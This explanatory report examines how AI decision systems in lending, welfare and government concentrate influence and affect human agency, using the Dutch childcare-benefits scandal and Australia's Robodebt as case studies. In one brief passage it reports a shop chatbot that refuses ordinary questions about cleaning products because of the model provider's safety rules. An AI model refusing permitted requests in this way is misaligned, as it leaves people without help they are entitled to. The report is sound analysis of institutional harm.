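# How AI in Government, Health Care, Finance and Infrastructure Affects Human Agency

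## What does it mean for AI to influence human agency?

Human agency is people's capacity to shape their lives and shared institutions through their choices. Much of that capacity depends on how institutions treat people. A bank's decision on a loan application can determine whether someone starts a business, and a decision by a hospital or benefits office can matter more. These institutions now make some of their decisions using artificial intelligence (AI), software that finds patterns in data and uses them to score, predict, recommend or act. Whoever builds, buys or regulates that software gains influence over other people's choices.

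Definitions of agency differ with their purpose. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview published by the American research organisation RAND, the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux describes agency as the capacity people use to set and pursue everything else they value. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) needed a definition for ranking dangers in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Under their definition, people lose agency when they delegate key decisions to AI, or when AI systems make decisions that diminish human control. Possible results include feeling disempowered, losing the ability to shape a fulfilling life and becoming mentally enfeebled. This definition is broad enough to cover both a small business that a bank's software has turned down and a student who can no longer write an essay unaided.

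A narrower account of agency is more useful for institutions. A person has agency over a matter to the extent that she meets three conditions: she has real options, can choose among them, and can contest the outcome or help change the rules. An option is real if she could take it, so a loan at an interest rate she cannot pay does not count. To choose, she needs information she can understand and enough time to use it. She might contest a decision through a phone call or a formal appeal, or help change the rules by voting for a different lending law. AI influences her agency when it affects any of these conditions, for better or worse.

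### One loan application, four kinds of influence

Take an invented applicant, Joan, a self-employed plumber who asks her bank for $15,000 to replace her van.

A bank's software may score Joan's application, compare the score with a cut-off and refuse her without any employee looking at the file. The bank has most of the influence because it chose to automate the decision and set the cut-off. The developer of the scoring model also has some, since the choice of training data can determine whether the model treats a plumber's irregular income as a warning sign. The state has influence through its rules on what the bank may score and what it must explain. The refusal leaves Joan with one fewer option, and she can contest it only if an employee has the authority to reopen the decision.

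Software may instead make a recommendation, so that Joan's file reaches a loan officer with a recommendation to decline. The officer formally holds the influence, but whether she does in practice depends on her working conditions. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and whether the system handles one task or many. An officer who has two minutes per file and overrides one recommendation in a thousand leaves the decision, for most purposes, to the bank's managers and the developer. Boudreaux himself sets out his own ideas before he consults a model, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it produces.

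Filtering happens before anyone has a decision to make. Joan opens a comparison app that shows her five of the forty loans on the market. One of the other thirty-five would have suited her, but nobody has refused her anything, so she has nothing to appeal. Boudreaux and his colleague Alvin Moon, a mathematician, use the term "agenda control" for power over which options people get to choose from. Boudreaux considers it the subtlest way AI could erode agency, because people never learn of the options the system left out. The app's operator holds this influence, perhaps together with lenders who pay for a high place in the list. The same thing can happen inside the bank if software picks which applications an officer sees.

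Software may also control a service directly. Suppose Joan gets her loan, and two months later a monitoring system freezes her account because a large payment for copper pipe looks like fraud. People find out only afterwards, and she cannot pay her suppliers until someone unfreezes the account. The bank has influence here because it switched the system on and can switch it off. If the law requires banks to block suspicious payments, the state shares that influence and may hold the larger part.

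Systems that act with little human direction make it harder to say who holds the influence. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes such systems by how far they have seven capacities: representing the environment, pursuing goals, attaching expected values to possible actions, making decisions, planning, learning from results that differ from expectations, and doing all of this without outside control. Agency in this sense is a capacity to act on the world. A robot vacuum cleaner has a little of it, and a driverless taxi needs much more, because the passenger only names a destination and the vehicle works out the rest, making split-second decisions with no time to consult anyone. Chai and Railton observe that, for now, people mostly set the goals of AI systems and leave the means open. A bank's managers could likewise tell a system to keep defaults below 3 percent and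 let it work out whose credit to cut, in which case no person would have chosen which customers lost credit.

The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed disagreed about which party matters most. One put general-purpose AI developers first, because they fix the design, objectives and constraints before anyone downstream works with the system. Another treated the user as primarily responsible when people lose agency to AI. A third, writing about bias, said that specialist developers often inherit decisions from a cloud provider and trust its bias checks to work as advertised. Joan's bank might buy its model from a firm that runs it on another company's servers, and she would have no way of knowing whose choices had counted against her.

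Concentration of influence means that fewer people, organisations or systems determine the outcomes of many others. If a bank replaces two hundred loan officers with one model, and a committee of five sets the cut-off for approving loans, influence over the bank's lending becomes more concentrated, even if the committee is wiser than the officers were.

### Individual and collective agency

Joan's individual agency includes her ability to get this loan, find a better one or make the bank reconsider. Citizens also have collective agency if together they can change how banks decide on loans, through legislation, regulators, courts or organised pressure from customers. Chai and Railton note that an organised group of agents can itself be capable of agency, and parliaments and credit unions seem to be examples.

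AI can benefit a borrower while weakening the public's control over lending. Software might approve Joan for a loan in four minutes, on better terms than any bank has offered her before, while legislators lose the ability to find out how such models work. Conversely, a regulator with full access to the model might endorse a rule that denies Joan a loan.

Boudreaux and Moon concentrate on collective agency, which they model mathematically. Boudreaux worries that each delegation to AI may make sense on its own, but thousands or millions of them could leave no human really deciding anything. This conjecture about where a trend leads is close to gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose collective influence step by step as AI replaces their participation in institutions. Joan at least knows that something has happened to her when she is refused, but a public that is losing control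 over lending may get no such sign, and Boudreaux thinks the loss could even feel like a convenience.

### Why critical sectors matter

Government, health care, finance, and infrastructure such as electricity, water and communications are critical sectors because people cannot readily do without their services. These sectors are harder to leave than most places where people meet AI. Joan can delete a music app if its recommendations annoy her, but she cannot choose to stop dealing with the tax office. She may change banks, but she needs an account somewhere, the move takes time, and the next bank may consult the same credit file. Ordinary sellers stay attentive because their customers can leave, but that threat is weak in these sectors. One expert on the panel said that most users can get certain services only by accepting terms that intrude on their privacy.

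Decisions in these sectors also affect later ones. Without the van, Joan takes fewer jobs, earns less and looks riskier to the next lender. Another panellist estimated a 30 percent probability of severe harm from AI discrimination because biased systems could shut whole groups out of economic opportunities, housing or health care, and these disadvantages could compound.

Saeri and colleagues asked experts how vulnerable 14 sectors are to AI risks. Finance, information and national security ranked as the three most vulnerable, and health care received a median rating of 4 out of 5 for both discrimination and overreliance on AI. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the public summary of the study, divides vulnerability into exposure, which is how far an organisation's people and operations depend on AI, and sensitivity, which is how much a failure would hurt it. Neither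 covers how hard it is for a customer or patient to go elsewhere, so the ratings are a poor guide to which sectors matter most for agency. They do suggest that experts expect problems in two of the four sectors in this report, finance and health care.

### Influence, harm and the human alternative

AI's influence can increase people's agency. Boudreaux says AI has increased his own because he can now write apps and build simulations he never expected to be able to make. Joan might get a loan through an AI model when a loan officer wary of self-employed applicants would have rejected her. Whether an influence is harmful depends on what would have happened without it.

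That comparison is harder than it sounds. One panellist asked whether the survey meant harm in absolute terms or harm compared with a world without the AI, and gave a medical example. Doctors can estimate kidney function with a statistical model. Some versions overestimate it for certain groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants and are more likely to die waiting. But the alternative may be an expensive blood test that these patients' insurance does not cover, so they might be even worse off without the estimate.

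Comparing a flawed lending model with an imaginary fair loan officer is misleading. The alternative to the model is often an employee with discretion, who can judge a case without a fixed rule, and those judgments can be arbitrary. An officer may be tired, know the applicant's brother or dislike her accent, and she will probably never find out. Discretion can also be concentrated in one person. In a town with one bank, a single manager may decide who can start a business.

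Loan officers and a central model go wrong in different ways, though. Officers' prejudices vary, so Joan can try another branch, whereas a central model will give her the same result at every branch. But an auditor can run ten thousand old applications through the model and count whom it refuses, which nobody can do with an officer. A sceptic on the panel objected that no one can trace an instance of discrimination back to a particular choice of data or training. If that is right, it limits what Joan can prove about why she was refused, but the auditor could still discover that the model refuses plumbers twice as often as accountants with the same repayment record.

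### How experts rank the loss of agency

Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. They recruited 272 people from 37 countries, each with at least two years in a relevant job or three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

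The 272 experts rated the severity of 24 risks for the period to 2030, each rating only the risks on which they claimed expertise. For loss of human agency and autonomy, 127 claimed expertise. For each risk they rated, experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or global democratic collapse. They did this twice, once assuming that organisations and governments add no AI-specific safeguards, and once assuming that they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

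Loss of agency was not among the five risks the experts rated most severe, which were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, and false information. Those five had mean scores between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. Loss of agency also fell outside the top five when all the experts picked the three risks that most concerned them. Weapons and cyberattacks led that list at 26.8 percent, followed by power centralization at 23.5 percent. The panel still gave each of the 24 risks, including loss of agency, at least a 5 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, even with pragmatic safeguards.

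The list of risks splits agency across more than one entry, which is one reason not to conclude that experts think it matters little. Power centralization, which covers AI-driven concentration of power and resources within certain groups, is closer to concentration of influence than the "loss of agency" entry is. Experts gave power centralization an 18 percent chance of catastrophic harm without new safeguards (95 percent confidence interval 12.1 to 24.8) and an 11 percent chance with them. One panellist linked the two risks, arguing that if people delegate more and more to the same tools from the top two AI companies, the owners of those tools gain influence whether or not anyone intended it.

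The severity scale also suits agency badly. Its ten areas of harm include physical harm, financial loss, civil rights and democratic norms, but none covers losing a say over one's own life. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told experts to use the highest severity level when several harms were possible. One expert therefore based a rating for loss of agency on suicides that might follow from emotional reliance on AI, and another cited financial losses above $10,000. Neither harm has much to do with Joan's chances of an appeal. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people may find the thresholds easier to picture for security harms than for gradual social change. They also suggest that the scale may miss part of what worries experts, who ranked overreliance on AI, a related risk, eighth by concern but twentieth by severity.

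The survey's category for people whom AI decisions affect indirectly, "affected stakeholders", fits Joan reasonably well. One panellist nevertheless complained that the survey had no category for someone like her, writing that when a person does not get a loan, the AI's user is the bank, not that person. The panel judged affected stakeholders highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and gave them minimal to moderate responsibility for addressing most of those risks.

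All of this is the opinion of specialists in AI risk who have no track record as forecasters. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which domain experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters did. Of the 826 experts whom the team invited and could track, 163 completed the survey, and those who took part may worry more about AI risk than their colleagues do. About 79 percent of the sample came from Europe or North America. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the work and reviewed its design, though Saeri and colleagues report that it had no influence on the data or the analysis. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that the team does not claim these harms will definitely happen, only that experts think they deserve attention now. The survey asked only about harm, so it does not estimate how much agency people might gain from AI.

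## Which ways of deploying AI concentrate influence?

How much influence an AI system concentrates depends less on how many people it reaches than on whether they have to pass its checks to get something they need, and what they can do if they fail. If every bank in a country used the same software to read the handwriting on cheques, the software would reach millions of people without giving anyone much power over them, because no customer's prospects would depend on it.

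The legal scholar Joseph Fishkin calls such an obstacle a bottleneck, a narrow place through which people must pass to reach a wide range of opportunities (*The Anti-Bottleneck Principle in Employment Discrimination Law*, 2014). His everyday examples include college entrance tests, degrees and the bar exam (University of Texas School of Law, *‘Bottlenecks’ Exposes Obstacles*, 2014). Money can be a bottleneck too, because people need it to achieve their other goals (*Bottlenecks*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews).

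If one employer in a large city checks applicants' credit histories, people with bad credit can work elsewhere. If credit checks become cheap and most employers buy them, the check becomes a severe bottleneck. Fishkin measures a bottleneck's severity by its strictness and pervasiveness. A requirement is strict if failing it rules a person out, and less strict if meeting it only helps. It is pervasive if it blocks a large share of the paths people might want to take.

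Fishkin cares how many people a bottleneck affects, but he considers that separately from its severity, so scale alone doesn't make a bottleneck severe. If ten million people a year apply for loans through one scoring model, but most lenders treat the score as one consideration among several and some ignore it, the bottleneck is mild. It is far more severe when software decides which households in an isolated town of 3,000 may connect to the only electricity network.

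A fair test can still be a severe bottleneck. Fishkin imagines a society in which one exam at eighteen settles everyone's career. Even if the exam were perfectly fair and those who failed had chosen not to study, he thinks they should have another way forward. Society can help people through a bottleneck, for example with language classes for someone who does not speak English, or give them a way around it, such as jobs that do not require English.

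*Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023), which builds a remedy on Fishkin's theory, shows that even a single algorithm need not be a severe bottleneck. In its example of a rich society, one algorithm ranks everyone, and the top 99 percent get good lives and meaningful work. A different 1 percent lose out each year, so nobody stays shut out for long. But whoever runs the algorithm could cut the share who do well from 99 percent to 60 percent next year, so influence is still highly concentrated. Fishkin's theory is a good guide to individual agency, but collective agency also depends on whether the public can overrule the operator.

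### Sharing a model or a supplier

Suppose all twelve lenders in Joan's region buy the same credit model. It gives her a score of 610, and every lender refuses applicants below 620. The model's developer now has influence that twelve credit managers used to have, and Joan can no longer get a different answer by applying to another lender. She could if some lenders set a lower cut-off or considered evidence that the model doesn't use, such as her order book. Lenders that share a model can still make different decisions, although *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) reports that dependence on the same vendors links applicants' outcomes across employers.

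Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that sharing an algorithm excludes more people. If 100 candidates apply for 90 jobs, ten won't get one whether the employers share one algorithm or use ninety different ones. More people would get jobs under varied algorithms if each employer hired everyone above a fixed score, but Hedden and Raghavan point out that this assumes extra jobs exist. Their argument applies well to hospital beds and public housing, but less well to loans, because a bank that finds another creditworthy customer can often lend more.

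A shared algorithm may even help Joan, partly because auditors can test it more easily. If the model responds to things she can change, a year of steadier income could also raise her score with all twelve lenders at once. Hedden and Raghavan consider the worry that rejected applicants could no longer learn from a rejection and do better next time. That would be true if a central platform scored people once and forwarded the result to every lender.

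Institutions can also depend on one company while using products that look unrelated. A hospital might buy an appointment assistant, a bank might buy software for handling complaints, and a water company might buy a call-centre system, all from different vendors that build on the same underlying model. The model's supplier gains influence over all three services, and each institution loses some choice over how its own service works. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shop whose chatbot refuses ordinary questions about cleaning products because the model provider's safety rules treat the subject as unacceptable. An update to the model can also introduce new errors without the shop's knowledge.

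An institution can prevent this by having a replacement that it has tested and can switch to before its users suffer. Otherwise, it has supplier dependence, meaning it cannot keep working at an acceptable standard without a particular outside provider. Buying from two vendors does not protect it if both rent their computers from the same cloud company.

Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, give some idea of how common such dependence might be. They used a language model to extract relationships between organisations from more than 13,000 public documents. The best-connected tenth of companies had about 80 percent of the recorded ties between companies, and about 85 percent of those involving AI models. Chip and computing suppliers were furthest upstream, mostly supplying others, while American federal agencies and the military were among the buyers furthest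 downstream. These figures count reported relationships and don't directly measure market share. The search missed private deals. It also started from 36 large model providers, so it was bound to find many ties to them.

### Why sensible institutions converge

Convergence can happen without anyone planning it. Hopkins and colleagues observe that only a few companies have the data, hardware and researchers to build the largest language models, so a hospital that wants a language model is unlikely to train its own. Similarly, Jain and colleagues explain that institutions share decision software because few can afford to develop their own.

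The easiest AI system for a hospital to adopt may be one that comes with software it already uses. Hopkins and colleagues report that in January 2025 Google added AI features to the business versions of its Workspace office software, raised the price by $2 a month and gave customers no way to opt out. A manager who wants a different assistant then has to justify paying for a second one.

Procurement rules can lead public bodies to choose the same supplier. For example, a county's tender might ask every bidder to name five similar authorities that already use its product. The rule protects taxpayers from untested software, but it also favours the company with the most customers. A neighbouring county that copies the tender will probably end up with the same supplier.

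The choice is then hard to reverse, because changing models may mean testing and adapting the new one, rebuilding the work that depends on it and retraining staff. The customer may also have to give up any analytics and developer tools the old supplier provided. Hopkins and colleagues add that a supplier with little competition can insist on terms that disclaim responsibility for the model's failures, leaving the customer responsible for them.

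Competition can lead institutions to use the same algorithm even when they would do better with different ones. Hedden and Raghavan describe a mathematical model, developed by Raghavan and the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg, in which two firms each hire one person. Each firm can use its own algorithm or a more accurate one that both share. For some levels of accuracy, each firm does better with the shared algorithm whatever the other firm does. Yet the two people hired would be better on average if both firms used their own algorithms, because two independent judgments contain more information than a single shared one.

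Institutions may not notice that influence is becoming concentrated. Jain and colleagues point out that one employer may not be alarmed by software that rejects people with gaps in their employment, because it cannot see that every other employer's software does the same. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which draws on British financial regulation, makes a similar point about failures: reasonable choices of supplier can create a shared dependency that individual firms cannot see or fix with their own controls.

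AI systems' choices may not stay similar, however. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) examines a freight market in which AI agents made extremely similar choices on the first day, but whether the similarity persisted depended on the market's institutions. Prices, capacities and ratings responded to the agents' choices. For instance, a haulier that everyone picks may run out of lorries, so some customers have to go elsewhere. In lending, the nearest equivalent is a rival that profits by lending to good customers whom everyone else refuses, but a benefits agency has no such rival.

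### How one institution can narrow choices

The way software and staff divide the work can also concentrate influence within a single institution. Suppose a benefits office gives each caseworker forty files in an eight-hour day, or 12 minutes per file, and software recommends a decision on each. A caseworker can accept the recommendation with one click, but rejecting it requires a written justification and a supervisor's signature. That takes about 48 minutes, the time allotted for four files.

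The caseworker may know that the software is wrong and accept its recommendation anyway. As with Joan's hurried loan officer, influence passes to the managers and the developer, and the claimant loses the chance to have someone consider her circumstances. The office could prevent this by making it as easy to disagree as to agree, perhaps with a one-line reason for either, and by excluding difficult cases from the daily target. But some obstacles to overriding the software may be worth keeping. If caseworkers override it mostly to refuse people they dislike, having to write down their reasons protects claimants.

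Filtering leaves staff free to choose, but only from what the software shows them. Suppose a city has 30 grants for small businesses and receives 600 applications. Software sends 60 to a committee, which debates them carefully and may feel fully in charge. But whoever wrote the filter's criteria has, in effect, already rejected the other 540.

Fishkin explains why a sensible organisation might use a bad filter. Careful reading takes time, so the first round of screening uses a cruder idea of merit than the final decision, and an employer may discard applications from people it would have hired. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that having a person read more applications does much good unless it changes who finally succeeds. The city could find out whether it would by mixing 20 randomly chosen rejected applications, unlabelled, into the committee's pile. If the committee keeps giving grants to these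 businesses, the filter is discarding good applications. To keep its influence, the committee also needs the power to change the filter and look at any application the filter has removed.

An institution gains a different kind of advantage when it acts first and leaves the affected person to appeal. A pension office might use software that stops payments to anyone who appears to have moved abroad and then sends them a letter. Suppose it stops 1,000 pensions in a year, 100 of them by mistake, and 40 of those 100 people appeal and win. The other 60 lose money they are entitled to, and the office records only 40 errors.

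The office gains influence because its version of events stands until someone overturns it, and the pensioner has fewer choices because she must contest it without the income she lives on. Giving her notice and time to reply before the payments stop would prevent most of this. Acting first makes sense when waiting would cause an irreversible loss, as when a thief is emptying a bank account. The institution could then review its decision within a day or two and automatically restore access if it cannot support its suspicion.

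### How one false flag spreads

An institution can also influence decisions it takes no part in, if others treat its AI system's output as fact. Hopkins and colleagues observe that AI systems increasingly use one another's outputs as inputs, even though those outputs are probabilistic estimates. Jain and colleagues note that bottlenecks can form a chain, with one decision feeding into the next. The operator of the first system gains influence over everyone further along the chain. Recipients lose the chance to judge the evidence for themselves, and the person concerned loses the chance of a fresh start. To prevent this, each output would have to carry a record of its source and uncertainty, and corrections would have to reach everyone who received it.

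Suppose Joan receives a housing benefit. A customer pays $4,200 into her account for a boiler that she is buying on his behalf. The benefits agency's software mistakes the payment for undeclared income and puts the probability of fraud at 71 percent. The agency's cut-off is 70 percent, so it stops her benefit and enters "fraud: yes" in a database that it shares with other organisations, without recording the 29 percent chance that she is innocent.

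Joan's bank, which checks the database every night, finds the entry, withdraws her overdraft and reports the withdrawal to a credit bureau. Meanwhile she has applied for a flat, and the landlord buys a report from a tenant-screening company that uses both the database and her credit file. A single mistake now looks like three separate pieces of evidence against her. Her tenant score has fallen from 640 to 560, and the landlord rejects anyone below 600. Hopkins and colleagues explain that when different inputs can produce the same output, it is hard to work backwards to the cause. The landlord sees only the score, and for all he knows, 560 means that Joan once failed to pay her rent.

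She could make three appeals and still not clear her name. The agency might restore her benefit but leave the entry in the database, which another department maintains. The bank might reply, accurately, that it withdraws overdrafts from anyone with a fraud entry and that she has one. If an employee makes an exception, the next nightly check could undo it. The landlord might send her to the screening company, which could say it copied the database correctly and send her back to the agency. Even if each appeal had a 70 percent chance of success, independent of the others, her chance of winning all three would be only about 34 percent.

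Joan needs the agency to withdraw the flag, notify everyone who received it and have them redo any decision that relied on it, because correcting only the agency's own file would leave those decisions in place. The bank would then restore her overdraft and correct its report to the credit bureau, and the screening company would recalculate her score, returning it to 640. This works only if the agency has kept a list of recipients and the recipients know which of their decisions used the flag.

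Hopkins and colleagues distinguish repair, which corrects a harm, from reparation, which compensates for it. The agency can repair Joan's record, but if the landlord has let the flat to someone else by the time it does, she can only get compensation for losing the flat.

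## What happens when governments automate decisions about citizens?

Tens of thousands of Dutch families went through something close to Joan's fictional case of being falsely flagged for fraud. The Netherlands pays part of the cost of childcare for parents who work or study. About 583,000 households were receiving this benefit when the Dutch privacy regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated the scheme. In 2013 the tax authority, which ran the scheme, began using a machine-learning model to choose which applications its staff should check. The Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021 over how the authority had treated parents. The model only selected people for checking, and much of the damage came from the rules and from what officials did after that.

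### How the Dutch model chose families

A letter to parliament from the Ministerie van Financiën (2021), the Dutch finance ministry, explains how the model worked. Employees gave it thousands of past applications that staff had judged correct or incorrect, and it learned which features tended to go with errors. The features included the family's income, its existing benefit debts, the type of childcare and the distance between home and the childcare address. Parents who paid only a small share of the childcare cost often scored high, because staff had found more errors in applications like theirs.

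Each month, before payments went out, the model gave every pending application a score from 0 to 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90 percent of applications scored below 0.2. The authority sent its reviewers the highest-scoring applications, but only as many as they had time to check. Whether a family was checked therefore depended partly on other families' scores and on how many reviewers were free that month.

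The reviewers saw neither the score nor the reason for it. They checked the application against the legal requirements and asked the parent for documents if something looked wrong. Hiding the score may have kept it from influencing the reviewers, but it also meant they couldn't tell a parent why the authority had picked her.

Accounts differ on what happened to the money in the meantime. *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International's investigation of the model, reports that families had their benefit suspended as soon as they were selected. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, new applicants waited between one month and several for their first payment, while existing recipients kept getting their old amount without any increase they had requested. Even by the ministry's account, the wait could get a new applicant into financial trouble before anyone had found a mistake.

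One feature was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Staff included it partly because of a fraud case involving Bulgarians at the time, and partly because they had found more errors in applications from people without a Dutch passport. Lacking citizenship raised the score, though people with dual nationality counted as Dutch. The feature lost predictive value as the model received more examples of correct applications from non-citizens, and the tax authority removed it from the childcare model in October 2018. The privacy regulator later ruled that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the authority €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data. According to Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, the regulator considered the violations more serious because citizens cannot choose whether to deal with the government.

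### How small errors became large debts

The benefit covered up to 96 percent of childcare costs for families on low incomes. The authority paid it in advance, worked out the final amount afterwards and reclaimed any excess. According to Amnesty International, the authority could reclaim everything it had paid if the childcare contract lacked a signature or if parents paid their own share late or incompletely.

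Suppose a mother's childcare costs €12,000 a year. The state pays 96 percent, or €11,520, and she pays only €400 of the remaining €480. If the state covered 96 percent of the €11,920 the provider received, her benefit would be €11,443.20, and she would have to return €76.80. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she has to return the full €11,520, which is 150 times as much. Poorer parents usually faced larger debts because they had received larger benefits.

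A second rule made the debt harder to repay. A reviewer could label a parent a fraudster however minor the error. If she had also received more than €10,000 in a year, or had to repay more than €3,000 in total, the authority automatically recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence" without checking whether either was true. Parents with that record could not repay in instalments. The authority had adopted the €3,000 threshold only to process thousands of requests for payment plans faster. Our invented mother would cross both thresholds because of a shortfall of €80.

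Officials also had a reason to reclaim as much as possible, because the authority had to show that its anti-fraud work recovered enough money to cover its costs. The Ministerie van Financiën concedes that parents wrongly lost some of their benefit when documents did not arrive or staff did not record them properly. It also says that the model was meant to catch errors early, before families ran up large debts. But the checks often created large debts themselves, because a family could lose its entire entitlement over a small error.

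Parents who asked which document was missing or wrong often got no answer. Going to court did not necessarily help. *Hadden de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen discriminerende effecten?*, a report by the Dutch human rights institute, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, explains that judges mainly considered the written reasons for a decision, which did not mention how the authority had chosen the parent for a check. Even parents who saw their files could not find out what had prompted the check, so they had no evidence to challenge their selection, though they could dispute the debt.

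The institute's study made that challenge easier by giving parents statistical grounds for suspecting discrimination. When parents bring a case to the institute, the tax authority must now show that it did not break equal-treatment law.

### How many families did the state harm?

Four government advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the design of the benefits system could quickly push people into serious financial trouble. Some families had lost their homes or gone bankrupt by December 2020, when a parliamentary committee concluded that the victims had suffered an unprecedented injustice.

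About 69,000 people came forward before the deadline at the end of 2023, and the state has recognised more than 43,000 of them as victims. Each victim receives at least €30,000, according to Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026). This government announcement adds that some 7,400 parents were still contesting their assessments in February. Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026) reports that the average payment is above €40,000.

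Some of the compensated parents may not have been victims. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 were not, citing seven sources and internal emails and memos (NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026). Much of the dispute is about letters the authority sent to ask parents for evidence when a childcare provider's annual statement was missing or differed significantly from the parent's application. It sent about 193,000 of these a year between 2007 and 2018. If a parent later said she had never received one, the agency handling compensation believed her, because it thought there were no complete records of what the authority had sent. In 2024 the agency learned that such records might exist.

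Palmen (2026), the state secretary responsible for the compensation, rejects the newspaper's figure. The records show that a letter was sent, but do not fully establish whether or how the parent responded, and many parents qualify on other grounds. But Palmen accepts that 87 percent of parents replied to the letters or reminders, and considers it unlikely that the authority lost replies on a large scale. Settling the matter would require reassessing every family, which Palmen has ruled out as impractical and upsetting for the parents. The figure of 43,000 is therefore the number of people the state recognised. The true number of victims could be lower, or higher if some families never came forward.

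There is also no figure for how many of them the model had selected. The letters came from a different process, which began before the model existed and compared providers' statements with parents' applications. About 34,000 parents qualified because of institutional bias in at least one year, but the agency did not systematically record what that bias was.

### Robodebt and the false average

Australia's Robodebt scheme aimed to recover overpayments from welfare recipients dating back to the 2010–11 financial year. It relied heavily on income averaging, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the financial regulator APRA's summary of the official inquiry. Dividing income this way created false debts. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds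 Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

Averaging spreads a person's annual income evenly over the year. Professor Whiteford, who analysed government data for the inquiry, told ANU Reporter that the department compared this average with the income people had reported while receiving benefits and based the debt on the difference (*Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*).

A hypothetical student, Liam, works full time from July to December and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights. In January he starts a course, stops working and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the remaining 13 fortnights of the tax year. In this simplified example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar he earns above A$300 a fortnight. He correctly reports that he is earning nothing and receives the full A$500.

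His income for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. That average is A$700 over the limit, which would reduce his benefit by A$350 a fortnight. Over the 13 fortnights he claimed, he appears to owe A$4,550, although he reported his income accurately and received what he was entitled to.

If Liam had instead worked steadily for A$1,000 a fortnight and hidden it, the calculation would have given the same A$4,550, this time correctly. The average therefore can't be used to determine whether a student reported their income honestly. Whiteford points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students were especially likely to have uneven earnings because the tax year and academic year do not coincide.

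The department raised debts based solely on an average, so recipients had to prove what they had actually earned. Liam, for example, might have to find payslips from a job he left six years ago.

Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that a tribunal struck down the use of averaging in numerous cases, yet Robodebt continued until 2019. A successful appeal restored one person's individual agency over one debt, but it gave the public no control over the method, which the government kept using despite heavy criticism from 2016 onwards. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* records the inquiry's 2023 finding that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal".

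### How much of the harm came from AI?

The Dutch model influenced which parents were checked, and the repayment rules largely determined how much they had to repay. If the authority had drawn names at random instead of using the model, it would have checked fewer poor and foreign-born parents, but our invented mother would still have owed €11,520 if her name had come up. If it had kept the model but made repayments proportional, it would have checked the same families and asked her for €76.80.

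Even the unequal selection was only partly caused by the model. The College voor de Rechten van de Mens compared how often people of foreign origin and people of Dutch origin faced various kinds of checks in two years.

| Type of check | How it selected people | Foreign origin relative to Dutch origin, 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk model | Learned from past applications | 8.39 times as often | 5.74 times as often |
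| "High benefit, high risk" | Picked out large benefits | 5.60 times as often | 3.52 times as often |
| CAF fraud investigations | Followed up signs of fraud, mainly at childcare providers | 16.10 times as often | Ended in 2018 |
| Checks before the final award | Re-examined the basis for the benefit | 1.6 times as often | 1.19 times as often |

The widest gap came from investigations into suspected organised fraud. Officials could widen a suspicion without using the model. Amnesty International reports that after an alert about 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants of that nationality. A simple rule that selected large benefits also produced a big disparity, but the model's was bigger, so the model may have added bias of its own. The Ministerie van Financiën attributes part of the pattern to people on low incomes getting the largest benefits, but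 does not rule out bias in the model.

Removing citizenship from the model would not have closed the gap alone. By 2018, the feature's influence had been shrinking for years, but the model still selected people of foreign origin almost six times as often. Many of them presumably had Dutch passports. A model with no information about nationality may still select one group more often if it uses features that are more common in that group, such as a low income.

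Benefit debts also continued after the authority stopped using the model in November 2019. The Dutch benefits system as a whole produced 576,000 large repayment demands in 2024, according to Accountancy Vanmorgen's *Kabinet* (2026). That report quotes the government's explanation that entitlement depends on income, which changes during the year. A family that slightly exceeds the savings limit can lose a benefit completely.

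Robodebt's mistake was to average people's earnings, and it involved no learned model. If the department had used their actual fortnightly earnings, it could have automated every other step and Liam would have owed nothing. Automation still mattered because it let the department make the mistake 400,000 times. Clerks could have made the same mistake, but it would have taken many of them to make it that often, and some might have questioned it.

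### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

In 2021, Amsterdam began testing whether a government could use AI to detect welfare fraud while treating applicants fairly. According to the city's entry in the Dutch register of government algorithms, it used a model called Smart Check to flag applications for social assistance for further investigation, based on 15 pieces of data about each application. An employee then examined the flagged applications. The city tested the model for bias by age, country of birth and nationality, among other characteristics.

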